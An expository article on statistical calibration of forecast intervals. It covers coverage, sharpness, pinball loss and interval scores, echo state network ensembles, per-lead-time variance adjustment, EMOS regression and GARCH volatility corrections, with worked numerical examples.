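# Penalized quantile regression for calibrated forecast intervals, and what it costs compared with adjusting the variance

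## Forecast intervals and what it means for them to be calibrated

A forecast interval is a lower and an upper bound that should contain a future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. Forecasters add intervals to point forecasts, which are single best guesses, because many decisions depend on how far off the guess may be. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives hospital planning and balancing electricity supply against demand as examples. The stated probability has to be right for the interval to help. A grid operator who holds reserves for everything inside a 95% interval will run short far too often if the interval contains only two outcomes in three. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probability and the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Forecasters also use the word for the procedure that produces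 this agreement.

In practice, the forecaster usually already has a model that gives point forecasts 1, 2, …, K steps ahead, and must attach a 95% interval to each. The number of steps ahead is the lead time, k, and the longest lead time, K, is the horizon. *Calibrated Forecasts of Quasi-Periodic Climate Processes with Deep Echo State Networks* (Bonas, Wikle and Castruccio, 2023) gives such intervals for monthly forecasts of the surface temperature of the tropical Pacific over three years (K = 36), as it swings between its warm El Niño and cold La Niña phases. Errors tend to grow with lead time, so the intervals need different widths, but the record of past errors from which to estimate them is often short. The forecaster can estimate the variance of the errors at each lead time, or fit their quantiles by regression with a penalty that stabilizes the fit.

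### Quantiles, coverage and sharpness

The q-quantile of an outcome Y is the value below which Y falls with probability q. If F(r) is the probability that Y is at most r, and F rises continuously, the q-quantile is the r that solves F(r) = q. The usual 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile, so the outcome is equally likely to fall below or above it.

When a distribution is skewed, some other interval is shorter than the equal-tailed one and just as likely to contain the outcome. However, Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that for the distributions that matter in practice, no loss function has an expected value that is smallest exactly at the shortest interval. A forecaster who aimed for the shortest interval would therefore have no sound criterion for fitting forecasts or ranking them. Such loss functions do exist for the equal-tailed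 interval because its two ends are quantiles.

Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes that the intervals should contain, and empirical coverage is the share they did contain. Over 36 monthly outcomes, empirical coverage moves in steps of 2.8 percentage points, so the nearest possible results on either side of 95% are 94.4% (34 hits) and 97.2% (35 hits). If the outcomes were independent, the empirical coverage of perfectly calibrated 95% intervals would have a standard deviation of about 3.6 points. The actual standard deviation is larger because the outcomes are not independent, since a forecast that runs too warm in March probably runs too warm in April as well.

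Correct coverage is also not hard to get if width does not matter. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, illustrated this with two imaginary weather forecasters. On each occasion, the state of the atmosphere, μ, is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The first forecaster knows μ and issues the outcome's distribution given μ. The second ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Their 95% intervals are μ ± 1.96 and 0 ± 2.77 respectively. Both contain 95% of outcomes in the long run, but the second forecaster's are 41% wider. Over 10,000 simulated occasions, the histogram that Gneiting and colleagues used to check calibration was essentially flat for both forecasters.

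Sharpness refers to how narrow the intervals are. Gneiting and colleagues proposed requiring calibration first, then preferring the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts. Most of the field has since adopted this rule.

### Coverage on average and coverage in each situation

Suppose a river is calm half the time and turbulent the other half, and a forecaster's 95% intervals contain every outcome in calm periods and 90% of outcomes in turbulent ones. Their average coverage is 95%, so they pass the test. But they are wider than necessary in calm periods, and they miss 10% of outcomes instead of 5% in turbulent periods, when somebody may be relying on the upper bound.

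Statisticians call the average version marginal coverage and the stricter version conditional coverage. With X for the situation at the time of the forecast and C(X) for the interval issued in it, the two requirements are

$$P(Y \in C(X)) = 0.95 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) = 0.95 \ \text{ for every } x.$$

The forecaster who ignores the state of the atmosphere issues intervals with the right coverage on average, but their coverage is badly off for particular values of μ. The interval 0 ± 2.77 contains 99.4% of outcomes when μ is 0 and 78% when μ is 2.

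Averaging over lead times can hide the same fault. If forecast errors are normal and their standard deviation at lead time k is √k, as in a random walk, a fixed interval of ±3.2 has 99.9% coverage one step ahead, then 97.6%, 93.5% and 89.0% at the next three steps. Coverage averages 95.0% over the four steps but is not 95% at any of them.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, start from the known result that no method can guarantee exact conditional coverage without assumptions about the distribution of the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) states this more sharply. If the situation x varies continuously, a method with such a guarantee has to issue trivial intervals, which are too wide to be informative. An exact value of x never recurs, so past data contain no sample of outcomes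 from it.

A forecaster can both aim for and check coverage at each lead time, because lead time takes only K values and each one recurs with every new set of forecasts. The forecaster can do this only approximately for coverage in each state of the weather or the market. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on methods that guarantee only marginal coverage, argues that anyone who cares about coverage in each state has to measure it separately.

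### The check loss and the interval score

To estimate a quantile from data one needs a loss function that is smallest, on average, at the quantile. For an error u, the outcome minus the stated value, the check loss at level q is

$$\rho_q(u) = u\,(q - 1\{u<0\}),$$

where 1{u<0} equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. The loss is therefore q·u when the outcome lies above the stated value and (1 − q)·|u| when it lies below. Machine learning researchers know it as the pinball loss. Write r for the stated value. Then

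$$E[\rho_q(Y-r)] = q\int_r^{\infty}(y-r)\,dF(y) + (1-q)\int_{-\infty}^{r}(r-y)\,dF(y),$$

$$\frac{d}{dr}\,E[\rho_q(Y-r)] = -q\,(1-F(r)) + (1-q)\,F(r) = F(r)-q,$$

$$F(r)-q < 0 \text{ below the } q\text{-quantile}, \quad = 0 \text{ at it}, \quad > 0 \text{ above it}.$$

The expected loss falls until r reaches the q-quantile and rises afterwards. This holds whatever the shape of F, which is the main advantage of the check loss over methods that start by assuming a normal distribution.

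If a forecaster states 30 °C as the 97.5% quantile of tomorrow's highest temperature and the day reaches 33 °C, u is 3 and the loss is 0.975 × 3 = 2.925. If the day reaches only 27 °C, u is −3 and the loss is 0.025 × 3 = 0.075. The loss for an outcome above the bound is 39 times the loss for one equally far below it, so a forecaster who wants a low total loss will set the bound high enough that outcomes exceed it on only one day in 40.

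The derivation concerns expected loss, but a forecaster has only a finite sample. *Beyond Pinball Loss*, by Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues, proves that for any quantile model with perfect average calibration on a finite data set, there is another model with lower check loss and worse calibration on the same data. In their simulated example, a neural network trained on the check loss kept lowering that loss on fresh test data while its calibration on those data got worse, and its final intervals were too narrow for the true noise. They report that regularization did not fix the problem. The paper is about very flexible models, and a regression with a few coefficients is much less prone to this problem. Even so, a low check loss does not guarantee correct coverage, so a forecaster has to check coverage as well.

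The interval score applies the same idea to both bounds at once. For an interval from a to b with nominal coverage 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

$$IS_\alpha = (b-a) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(a-y)\,1\{y<a\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-b)\,1\{y>b\},$$

and lower is better. The forecaster pays the width of the interval every time and, on a miss, a fine proportional to the distance of the miss. At 95% the multiplier 2/α is 40. An interval from 20 to 30 costs 10 if the outcome lands inside and 10 + 40 = 50 if the outcome is 31. The score is 2/α times the sum of the check losses of the two bounds at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, so its expected value too is smallest at the true quantiles.

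Narrow intervals score well only if they seldom miss, or miss by little. In the example of the two weather forecasters, whose coverage is identical, the expected interval score is 4.68 for the one who knows the state of the atmosphere and 6.61 for the one who ignores it. Brehmer and Gneiting showed that the interval score is, up to rescaling, the only loss function suited to equal-tailed intervals that treats misses above and below alike and does not change when all values shift by a constant. Large forecasting competitions, including the M4 and M5, have used scaled or unscaled versions of it.

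### Collecting the errors

Both bounds depend on how wrong the forecasts tend to be, and the way to find out is to forecast a stretch of the past as if it had not happened yet. Bonas and Castruccio (2021), in *Calibration of Spatio-Temporal Forecasts from Citizen Science Urban Air Pollution Data*, set the procedure out for an early-warning problem in San Francisco. They fit the model on data up to time T and forecast K steps ahead from there. Then they move the starting point, or origin, forward by K steps, let the model see the outcomes up to the new origin, and forecast again. Each such stretch is a calibration window. Subtracting each forecast from its outcome gives a table of errors with one row per window and one column per lead time. With a horizon of 20 and ten windows, the cells of the table hold the errors for these times:

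| Window | Origin | Lead time 1 | Lead time 2 | … | Lead time 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T+1 | T+2 | … | T+20 |
| 2 | T+20 | T+21 | T+22 | … | T+40 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | T+180 | T+181 | T+182 | … | T+200 |

Each column contains the model's errors at one lead time, and each row contains the errors from one set of forecasts as the lead time increases. Neighbouring errors in a row are usually similar.

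Several windows are better than one because any single window may contain an outlier or a sudden shift in level. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) gives this as the reason to move the origin when comparing forecasting models, and it also applies to measuring their errors. The R function described in *Time series cross-validation* (R Documentation) returns the errors from a rolling origin for any forecasting method the user supplies.

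Every window set aside for calibration shortens the record on which the model can train. Bonas and Castruccio advise taking as many windows as possible without hurting the forecasts in the earliest ones. In the tropical Pacific, where satellite-era data began in 1981, Bonas and colleagues had five windows, and so five errors per lead time. Even ten errors are too few to estimate a 97.5% quantile directly, since the largest of ten is on average near the 91% quantile. Any calibration method for such data therefore has to assume a shape for the distribution or use information from neighbouring lead times.

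Calibration is much easier to check when horizons are short and records are dense. *Modeling High-Resolution Spatio-Temporal Wind with Deep Echo State Networks* (2024) reports forecasts up to three hours ahead from 8,757 hourly origins, which gives thousands of errors at each of the three horizons. But the forecast windows overlap, so an unforeseen gust causes errors in the forecasts from several origins, and the errors carry less information than the same number of independent errors would.

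A model's errors on its training data are too small to set the width of a forecast interval, because the fitting procedure chose the coefficients to make those errors small. In ordinary linear regression with p coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ², the average squared error is about σ²(1 − p/n) on the training data and σ²(1 + p/n) on new outcomes at the same inputs. For 20 coefficients and 100 observations, these are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ². If the errors are normal, a nominal 95% interval built from the first figure contains about 89% of new outcomes. Penalizing the coefficients narrows the gap but does not close it. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, gave the lower accuracy outside the training data as the reason that intervals in general tend to be too narrow.

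Multi-step forecasts add another difficulty. Fitting errors are typically one-step errors, made when the model is given the true recent values, but a forecast 20 steps ahead may depend on 19 earlier forecasts, each with its own error.

### Echo state networks and why their ensembles are overconfident

Much of the work on calibrating intervals across lead times concerns one type of model, the echo state network. It is a recurrent neural network, meaning one that carries a hidden state forward from step to step, and its peculiarity is that the forecaster draws the internal weights at random and never trains them. In its simplest form the hidden state $h_t$, a vector of some tens or hundreds of numbers, follows

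$$h_t = g\!\left(\frac{\nu}{|\lambda_W|}\,W h_{t-1} + U x_t\right),$$

where $x_t$ holds recent observations, g is a nonlinear function such as the hyperbolic tangent, W and U are random matrices in which most entries are zero, and $|\lambda_W|$ is the size of the largest eigenvalue of W. Setting ν below 1 is meant to make the influence of the starting state fade with time, which is the "echo state" property. The forecast is a linear combination $B^\top h_t$, and the matrix B is the only part that the forecaster fits. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on the squared coefficients, gives it in closed form as $(H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1}H^\top Y$, with the past hidden states as the rows of H and the past outcomes as the rows of Y.

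Different random weights give different forecasts. In *An Ensemble Quadratic Echo State Network for Nonlinear Spatio-Temporal Forecasting*, McDermott and Wikle (2017) drew the weights many times, fitted B for each draw, and used the spread of the resulting forecasts to measure uncertainty. *Data-driven characterization of spatiotemporal chaos using ensemble reservoir computing* (2026) uses the standard deviation across such networks as its measure of predictive uncertainty.

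The ensemble's members differ only in their random weights. They learn from the same data and share the errors of their model class, so an error common to all of them shifts the whole ensemble without widening its spread. The spread also excludes the noise in the outcome itself, which would remain even if every network were perfect. *Deep Echo State Networks with Uncertainty Quantification for Spatio-Temporal Forecasting* (McDermott and Wikle, 2018) acknowledges that its ensemble may not account for every source of uncertainty. It cites the detail lost when a map is compressed into a few spatial patterns, and the error in the estimated regression coefficients and residual variance. Adding more networks does not capture the missing uncertainty. In the paper's applications, the results hardly changed beyond 100 networks, as one would expect if adding networks only makes the estimate of the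 same incomplete spread more precise.

The problem gets worse at long horizons in the scheme that Bonas and colleagues use. They average the ensemble's forecasts for each step and feed that average into every network as the input for the next step. This discards the networks' disagreement at each step, when it should accumulate. Feeding each member's forecast forward separately would preserve the disagreement, but Bonas and Castruccio point out that the resulting ensemble of ensembles quickly requires too much computation.

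The shortfall in coverage is large. For the tropical Pacific, nominal 95% intervals from the raw ensemble contained the observed value in 22 of 36 months (61.1%). Across thirty runs of a climate model, coverage averaged 68.1%, with a standard deviation of 20.8 percentage points. Bonas and Castruccio tested the ensemble on Lorenz-96, a set of 40 coupled equations that meteorologists use as a toy atmosphere, and found median coverage of 77.5% for the 95% intervals, 58.3% for the 80% and 41.2% for the 60%.

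If the errors in the Lorenz-96 data are normal and centred on zero, 77.5% coverage for the 95% intervals means that the ensemble's standard deviation was about 0.62 of what it should have been. With the same factor, coverage would be 57% for the 80% intervals and 40% for the 60% intervals, each within 1.5 percentage points of what Bonas and Castruccio found. On those data, the ensemble's distribution therefore had about the right shape but was too narrow, and widening every interval by a factor of 1.6 would have corrected most of the undercoverage on average. However, the forecaster cannot determine from a single factor how much to widen the intervals at lead time 1 and how much at lead time 20.

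## Calibrating intervals by adjusting the variance

The table of past errors has one column per lead time, so a forecaster can estimate a separate width from each column. Bonas and Castruccio do this with standard deviations, assuming that the errors are normal and do not shrink as the lead time grows. Under those assumptions, one standard deviation per lead time determines the interval at every nominal coverage. With Wikle, they later tested the method on ocean temperatures.

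### From the table of errors to an interval

Let $R_k(w)$ be the error at lead time k in window w, and n the number of windows. The forecaster goes through five steps for each series, for example for each sensor in a network:

1. Group the errors by lead time, so that group k holds $R_k(1), \dots, R_k(n)$.
2. Take the standard deviation of each group, $\hat\sigma_k = \sqrt{\sum_w (R_k(w)-\bar R_k)^2/(n-1)}$, where $\bar R_k$ is the group's mean error.
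3. Fit a smooth curve to these deviations that never falls as k grows, and read the smoothed values $\tilde\sigma_k$ off it. Bonas and Castruccio use a cubic spline, which is a curve made of cubic pieces, and constrain its slope to be zero or more.
4. Multiply by the normal quantile. The interval is the forecast plus or minus $z\tilde\sigma_k$, where z is 1.96 for 95%, 1.28 for 80% and 0.84 for 60%.
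5. Check the result with the probability integral transform, explained below.

Suppose the standard deviations at lead times 1 to 3 are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.72. The last two are out of order. Instead of fitting the spline, one can replace both with their average by hand, which gives 0.50, 0.76 and 0.76. The 95% intervals are then the forecast plus or minus 0.98, 1.49 and 1.49. Without the smoothing, the half-width would have risen to 1.57 and then dropped to 1.41, as if the third step were easier to predict than the second.

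Such reversals are mostly noise. The standard deviation of n independent normal errors has a relative standard error of about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 16% with twenty windows and 35% with five. A drop from 0.80 to 0.72 is 10%, which is smaller than either.

For some series, though, errors shrink at longer lead times. *Machine-learning-based probabilistic forecasting of solar irradiance in Chile* (Baran, Marín and colleagues, 2025) studies forecasts that start at midnight UTC and run for 48 hours. The errors are largest at lead times of 15 and 16 hours, when the sun is strongest, and vanish at night, when both the forecast and the outcome are zero. A curve that never falls would make the night intervals at least as wide as the afternoon ones. A forecaster with such data has to drop the constraint or apply it only across lead times that fall at the same hour of the day.

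The probability integral transform (PIT) of an outcome is the value of the forecast's cumulative distribution function at that outcome. Here it is $\Phi(R_k/\tilde\sigma_k)$, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the forecast distribution F is right and continuous, the PIT is uniform between 0 and 1, because

$$P(F(Y)\le u) = P(Y\le F^{-1}(u)) = u.$$

The forecaster draws a histogram of the PIT values and checks whether it is flat. A U shape means too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the intervals are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope suggests bias. If the forecaster computes the PIT values from the same errors used to set the widths, the histogram mainly tests the shape of the distribution, since the scale fits those errors by construction.

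Bias in the forecasts can reduce coverage. Step 2 subtracts the mean error and the algorithm returns only standard deviations, so a steady bias neither widens nor shifts the interval. The nominal 95% interval covers 92% if the bias is half a standard deviation, and 83% if it is one standard deviation. Adding the mean past error to the forecast would remove the problem, though the mean error is uncertain when there are few windows.

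The multiplier 1.96 is correct when the standard deviation is known, but here the forecaster has estimated it. If the errors are unbiased, independent and normal, and there is no smoothing, the nominal 95% interval covers 93.5% on average with twenty windows and only 88% with five. Multipliers of 2.09 and 2.78 respectively, from Student's t distribution, restore 95% coverage. Smoothing recovers some of the lost coverage by pooling neighbouring lead times, but it cannot recover all of it because the errors in one row of the table resemble each other.

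### Tests on simulated weather and on San Francisco's air

Bonas and Castruccio first tried the procedure on data from the Lorenz-96 equations, in which 40 variables sit on a ring and each one responds to its neighbours:

$$\frac{dY_\ell}{dt} = (Y_{\ell+1}-Y_{\ell-2})\,Y_{\ell-1} - Y_\ell + F.$$

They simulated ten runs from random starting points, with the constant forcing F set to 4.5. They trained a three-layer echo state network on 980 time points and used it to forecast the next 20. They used twenty windows of 20 steps each for calibration.

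They then applied the method to fine-particle pollution measured every four hours by 44 privately owned sensors in San Francisco from January to May 2020. The network forecast the last five days (30 steps). The table gives median coverage, in percent.

| Data | Intervals | 95% | 80% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96 | Raw ensemble | 77.5 | 58.3 | 41.2 |
| Lorenz-96 | Adjusted variance | 94.2 | 80.9 | 62.0 |
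| San Francisco | Raw ensemble | 99.0 | 96.7 | 90.6 |
| San Francisco | Adjusted variance | 94.3 | 81.6 | 65.4 |

On Lorenz-96, the average gap between nominal and empirical coverage fell from 19.3 percentage points to 1.2. The same standard deviations produced all three intervals, so the close match at every level is also evidence that the errors were nearly normal. This test is easy because the equations never change, so errors from the calibration windows are a good guide to later errors.

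In San Francisco the raw intervals were too wide, and the adjustment narrowed them. The procedure can do this because it discards the ensemble's spread and uses only the errors. A forecaster who assumed that ensembles are always overconfident and widened these intervals by 1.6, the factor that suits Lorenz-96, would have made them worse.

The San Francisco forecast errors may also be non-normal. After the adjustment, the 60% intervals cover 65.4%, while the 95% intervals fall slightly short. Errors that cluster near zero and have heavy tails produce this pattern. For errors from a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, 95%, 80% and 60% normal intervals with the correct standard deviation cover 94.8%, 84.1% and 67.3%. Intervals that are too wide at some lead times and too narrow at others could produce a similar pattern.

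Adjusting the variance does not improve the forecasts, so the sharpness of the calibrated intervals depends on the model. On Lorenz-96, the median squared error was 0.66 for the three-layer network, 1.26 for a one-layer network, and 2.90 for a conventional long-memory time-series model. If the errors average zero, these figures imply calibrated 95% half-widths of about 1.6, 2.2 and 3.3.

### Intervals for averages and differences

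A health official may want an interval for the average pollution across the city, or for the difference between two districts. The widths for single sensors are not enough for this, because the answer depends on whether the sensors' errors occur together. Bonas and Castruccio divide each error by its smoothed standard deviation and estimate the correlation matrix C of the results, assuming that they are jointly normal. At a given lead time, with m series and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the error variances are

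$$\text{difference: } \sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2C_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j, \qquad \text{average: } \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}\sigma_i\sigma_j.$$

The rest of the procedure is unchanged: take the square root and multiply by 1.96.

Correlation between series matters more for their average as the number of series grows. If all m series have the same standard deviation and their average correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the average error is $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$ times what it would be under independence. For 44 sensors and a modest average correlation of 0.25, the factor is 3.4. A 95% interval that ignores the correlation would contain the average only 43% of the time, close to the 44.0% that Bonas and Castruccio found.

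Estimating C is harder than estimating the standard deviations, because forty variables have 780 pairwise correlations and the Lorenz-96 calibration had 400 sets of errors, many of them similar to their neighbours. Bonas and Castruccio also tried a penalized estimate that sets weak correlations to zero. For San Francisco, they fitted a spatial model in which correlation depends on the distance and direction between sensors, and blended it with the sample correlations. The table gives the coverage for both data sets. Its difference rows use only pairs of neighbouring series with correlations between 0.4 and 0.6 in absolute value.

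| Data and quantity | Correlations used | 95% | 80% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, difference | None | 94.7 | 82.4 | 63.9 |
| Lorenz-96, difference | Sample | 90.9 | 75.5 | 56.8 |
| Lorenz-96, difference | Penalized | 93.8 | 80.5 | 61.8 |
| Lorenz-96, average | None | 99.9 | 96.5 | 82.5 |
| Lorenz-96, average | Sample | 91.6 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| Lorenz-96, average | Penalized | 99.0 | 90.6 | 72.7 |
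| San Francisco, difference | None | 98.3 | 93.1 | 81.0 |
| San Francisco, difference | Spatial blend | 96.7 | 88.3 | 74.1 |
| San Francisco, average | None | 44.0 | 28.1 | 16.5 |
| San Francisco, average | Spatial blend | 94.4 | 80.0 | 64.6 |

The large improvement for the San Francisco average is partly due to how Bonas and Castruccio chose the weight of the blend, which was set to bring coverage of this average as close as possible to its nominal value. The differences are a fairer test. For them, the blend reduced the average excess coverage from 12.5 to 8.0 points, so most of the error remained.

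On Lorenz-96, the penalized estimate of C was closest for differences and the sample estimate was closest for averages. Ignoring correlation made the intervals for the average too wide there, but far too narrow in San Francisco. Errors in the Lorenz-96 variables can have opposite signs and cancel out, while a change in the wind over a city probably affects most of its sensors the same way.

### Where the normal assumption fails

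Suppose forecast errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, shifted down by 1. Their mean is then 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so a forecaster who adjusts the variance perfectly will issue the normal intervals ±1.96 and ±1.28. No error can be below −1, which means that neither lower bound ever fails. The chances of exceeding the upper bounds are

$$P(R>1.96)=e^{-2.96}=5.2\%, \qquad P(R>1.28)=e^{-2.28}=10.2\%.$$

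The nominal 95% interval covers 94.8% of outcomes, which is close to nominal, but every miss is above the interval. Outcomes exceed the upper bound twice as often as the intended 2.5%, which matters to anyone who builds a flood wall or holds reserves up to that bound. The correct interval, from −0.97 to 2.69, is 7% narrower than the normal one and has a much higher upper bound.

The nominal 80% interval covers 89.8% of outcomes, so here the coverage is wrong as well. Shrinking the half-width from 1.28 to 0.94 would reduce coverage to 80%, but 5.7% of outcomes would then fall below the interval and 14.3% above it. No choice of variance gives a symmetric interval with 10% of outcomes on each side. The problem is easy to see in the PIT histogram, which has no values below Φ(−1) = 0.16.

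Transforming the data can often help. Bonas and Castruccio took logarithms of the pollution data because concentrations are skewed and their logarithms are closer to normal. Coverage for a single sensor is the same on both scales, since an outcome lies between two bounds exactly when its logarithm lies between their logarithms. If the forecast is 8 micrograms per cubic metre and the standard deviation on the log scale is 0.5, the 95% interval runs from 8/2.66 = 3.0 to 8 × 2.66 = 21.3. It extends much further above the forecast than below it, which is appropriate for skewed concentrations.

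Transforming back is less simple for averages. The mean of the logarithms corresponds to the geometric mean of the concentrations, so the 94.4% coverage for San Francisco applies to the geometric mean and not to the ordinary average, which an official would probably ask for. Taking logarithms also helps only when the skewness has roughly the right form, so it does not help with a series whose errors are skewed upwards in summer and downwards in winter.

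### One inflation factor per lead time

A forecaster whose model already issues usable intervals can stretch them instead of replacing them. Ma, López-Oriona and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity*, do this for road traffic. Their neural network estimates the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of each sensor's reading, and they choose a factor s for each lead time from data that the network did not train on. With m for the median and l and u for the lower and upper quantiles, the new bounds are

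$$l' = m - s\,(m-l), \qquad u' = m + s\,(u-m).$$

To find s, the forecaster can calculate the factor by which each past interval would have to be stretched to just reach its outcome y. This factor is (y − m)/(u − m) if the outcome was above the median and (m − y)/(m − l) if it was below. For an interval from 50 to 80 with median 60, an outcome of 90 gives a factor of 1.5. The stretched interval contains an outcome exactly when s is at least that outcome's factor, so for 80% coverage the forecaster sets s to the 80% quantile of these factors.

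The method preserves any asymmetry in the original interval and does not assume a normal distribution. If u is twice as far from the median as l before stretching, it is still twice as far afterwards. But the method needs more data. Estimating the 95% quantile of the factors from ten past forecasts is difficult for the same reason as estimating an error quantile from ten errors. Ma and colleagues had hundreds of sensors and many days of readings. They treat the step as optional and do not report coverage with and without it, so we can't tell from their results how much it helps.

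A factor chosen to calibrate 80% intervals may not calibrate 95% intervals. Assuming normal errors, the raw 60% intervals in San Francisco were twice as wide as they should have been, while the raw 95% intervals were only 1.3 times as wide. A forecaster who needs intervals at several coverage levels therefore has to choose a factor for each level.

### Regressing the mean and variance on the ensemble

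The spline method gives every forecast at lead time k the same width, whether the weather is settled or stormy. Weather services can often do better, because the members of their ensembles, which are runs of a weather model with different starting conditions or different physics, tend to disagree more when the forecast is less certain. In 2005, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced a regression that uses this disagreement and corrects bias at the same time. Forecasters call it EMOS, for ensemble model output statistics. *Combining low-dimensional ensemble postprocessing with reordering methods* (2015) gives the standard version for temperature. For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ with variance $s^2$, the outcome has the distribution

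$$Y \sim N\big(a+b_1x_1+\dots+b_Mx_M,\;\; c+d\,s^2\big).$$

The coefficients a and b correct the centre of the forecast. If the ensemble's spread is uninformative, d will be near zero and the interval will have a constant width set by c. If the ensemble is merely too narrow by a constant factor, c will be near zero and d will be above 1. The raw Lorenz-96 ensemble, whose standard deviation was about 0.62 of what it should have been, would need d ≈ 2.6.

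Suppose c = 1 and d = 1.5 for a temperature forecast. On a day when the members' standard deviation is 1 °C, the predicted variance is 2.5 °C² and the 95% half-width is 3.1 °C. When the members' standard deviation is 3 °C, the half-width is 7.5 °C. The spline method would give the same width on both days.

To fit the coefficients, forecasters usually minimize the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) over past pairs of forecasts and outcomes. For a forecast distribution F and an outcome y, this is

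$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx = 2\int_0^1\rho_q\big(y-F^{-1}(q)\big)\,dq.$$

The right-hand side is twice the check loss, averaged over all quantile levels. EMOS and quantile regression can therefore have much the same objective. However, EMOS considers only normal distributions, so a few coefficients determine all the quantiles. EMOS therefore needs much less data if the distribution really is normal, but if it is skewed, the result is only the best normal approximation.

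For a normal distribution the integral has a closed form. With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and φ for the standard normal density, it equals $\sigma[z(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-1/\sqrt{\pi}]$, which takes little computation to evaluate and differentiate. According to *Vine copula based post-processing of ensemble forecasts for temperature* (2018), the 2005 paper found that minimizing the CRPS gave better forecasts than maximum likelihood, and that letting the variance depend on the ensemble represented the uncertainty more accurately than keeping it constant. The method is still widely used. *COBASE* (2025) fits the mean and variance from the ensemble's mean and variance, with a standard numerical optimizer.

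The forecaster can replace the normal distribution when it is clearly wrong. Solar irradiance cannot be negative and is exactly zero at night, so Baran and colleagues use a normal distribution that moves all probability below zero to zero. Their location parameter depends on the ensemble mean and the share of members that predict zero. The logarithm of their scale parameter depends on the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation. Modeling the logarithm of the scale keeps the scale positive without further constraints.

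They fit this model separately for each of the 48 lead times and for up to six groups of stations with similar climates and forecast errors. Each day's forecast therefore requires up to 288 models, each with five coefficients fit to an average of 425 cases from the preceding 85 days. This still takes negligible computation compared with running the weather model. EMOS needs far more past cases than the five windows available for the tropical Pacific, where the forecaster could hardly tell whether the spread was informative.

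### A variance that changes over time

Errors also come in clusters. If a forecast of electricity demand was badly wrong yesterday, today's is more likely to be badly wrong too, and the ensemble may not reflect this. Economists model such clusters with GARCH (generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), in which each period's variance depends on the previous period's squared error and variance. *Time Series based Ensemble Model Output Statistics for Temperature Forecasts Postprocessing* (2024) adds a GARCH variance to EMOS. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (Cho and Matteson, 2026) applies GARCH to the errors of any forecaster that issues quantiles.

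They tested it on three foundation models for time series: Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. These are neural networks that have trained on many different series and can forecast a new one without further fitting. They issue deciles, from the 10% to the 90% quantile. For each lead time, Cho and Matteson proceed as follows:

1. Summarize each forecast's deciles as one standard deviation, $\hat\sigma_t$, by fitting a normal distribution to them with least squares.
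2. Divide each past error by the standard deviation the model had forecast for it. The result, $e_t$, has a variance near 1 whenever the model has judged its uncertainty correctly.
3. Fit a GARCH model to the last 256 of these values. In its basic form the variance follows $s_t^2=\omega+a\,e_{t-1}^2+b\,s_{t-1}^2$.
4. Forecast s for the lead time in question, and multiply the model's standard deviation by it. The bounds are $\hat y+\hat\sigma\,s\,F^{-1}(\alpha/2)$ and $\hat y+\hat\sigma\,s\,F^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$, where F is the fitted distribution of the errors after scaling.

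In step 3, Cho and Matteson choose among six candidates, each combining one of three variance equations with either a normal or a skewed t distribution. Two of the equations let positive and negative errors have different effects. The method can therefore handle both skewness and heavy tails. They fit every candidate to the first 80% of the 256 values, keep the one whose coverage is most accurate on the rest, and refit it to all 256. The choice is noisy because only about 51 values remain for the comparison, and the coverage of a perfect 80% interval over 51 independent outcomes has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points.

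Suppose ω = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, so the long-run variance is 1. If the true standard deviation of the errors jumps from 1 to 5 and the first error after the jump is 5, the next variance is 0.1 + 0.2 × 25 + 0.7 = 5.8. The half-width of a normal 80% interval then rises from 1.28 to 3.09, which is more than a third of the way to the correct value of 6.41 after one step.

Cho and Matteson compare this with quantile tracking, which widens the interval by a fixed amount after each miss and narrows it by a smaller amount after each hit. With their step size, a miss would increase the half-width from 1.28 to only about 1.31. They prove that, for a large enough jump and a first error of typical size, the GARCH interval is closer to the correct one at the next step, but the proof covers only that step. If the large error occurred by chance and the true standard deviation never changed, the GARCH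 intervals will be too wide for some time.

The tests used daily bicycle rentals in Washington, electricity demand in New York State, nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena and the flow of the Colorado River, with lead times of 1 to 16 days. Cho and Matteson measured coverage over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and computed its root mean squared deviation from the nominal 80%. If outcomes were independent, perfect intervals would deviate by 4.0 percentage points by chance.

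At lead times of 1 to 4 days, the models' own intervals deviated by 7.3 to 12.0 points, depending on the model and series, and the corrected ones by 4.5 to 6.4. The correction narrowed some intervals and widened others. For TimesFM on the Colorado River, the median width fell by 13% while coverage stayed at 81%. On electricity demand 9 to 16 days ahead, the correction raised TimesFM's coverage from 66% to 80% and made its intervals a third wider.

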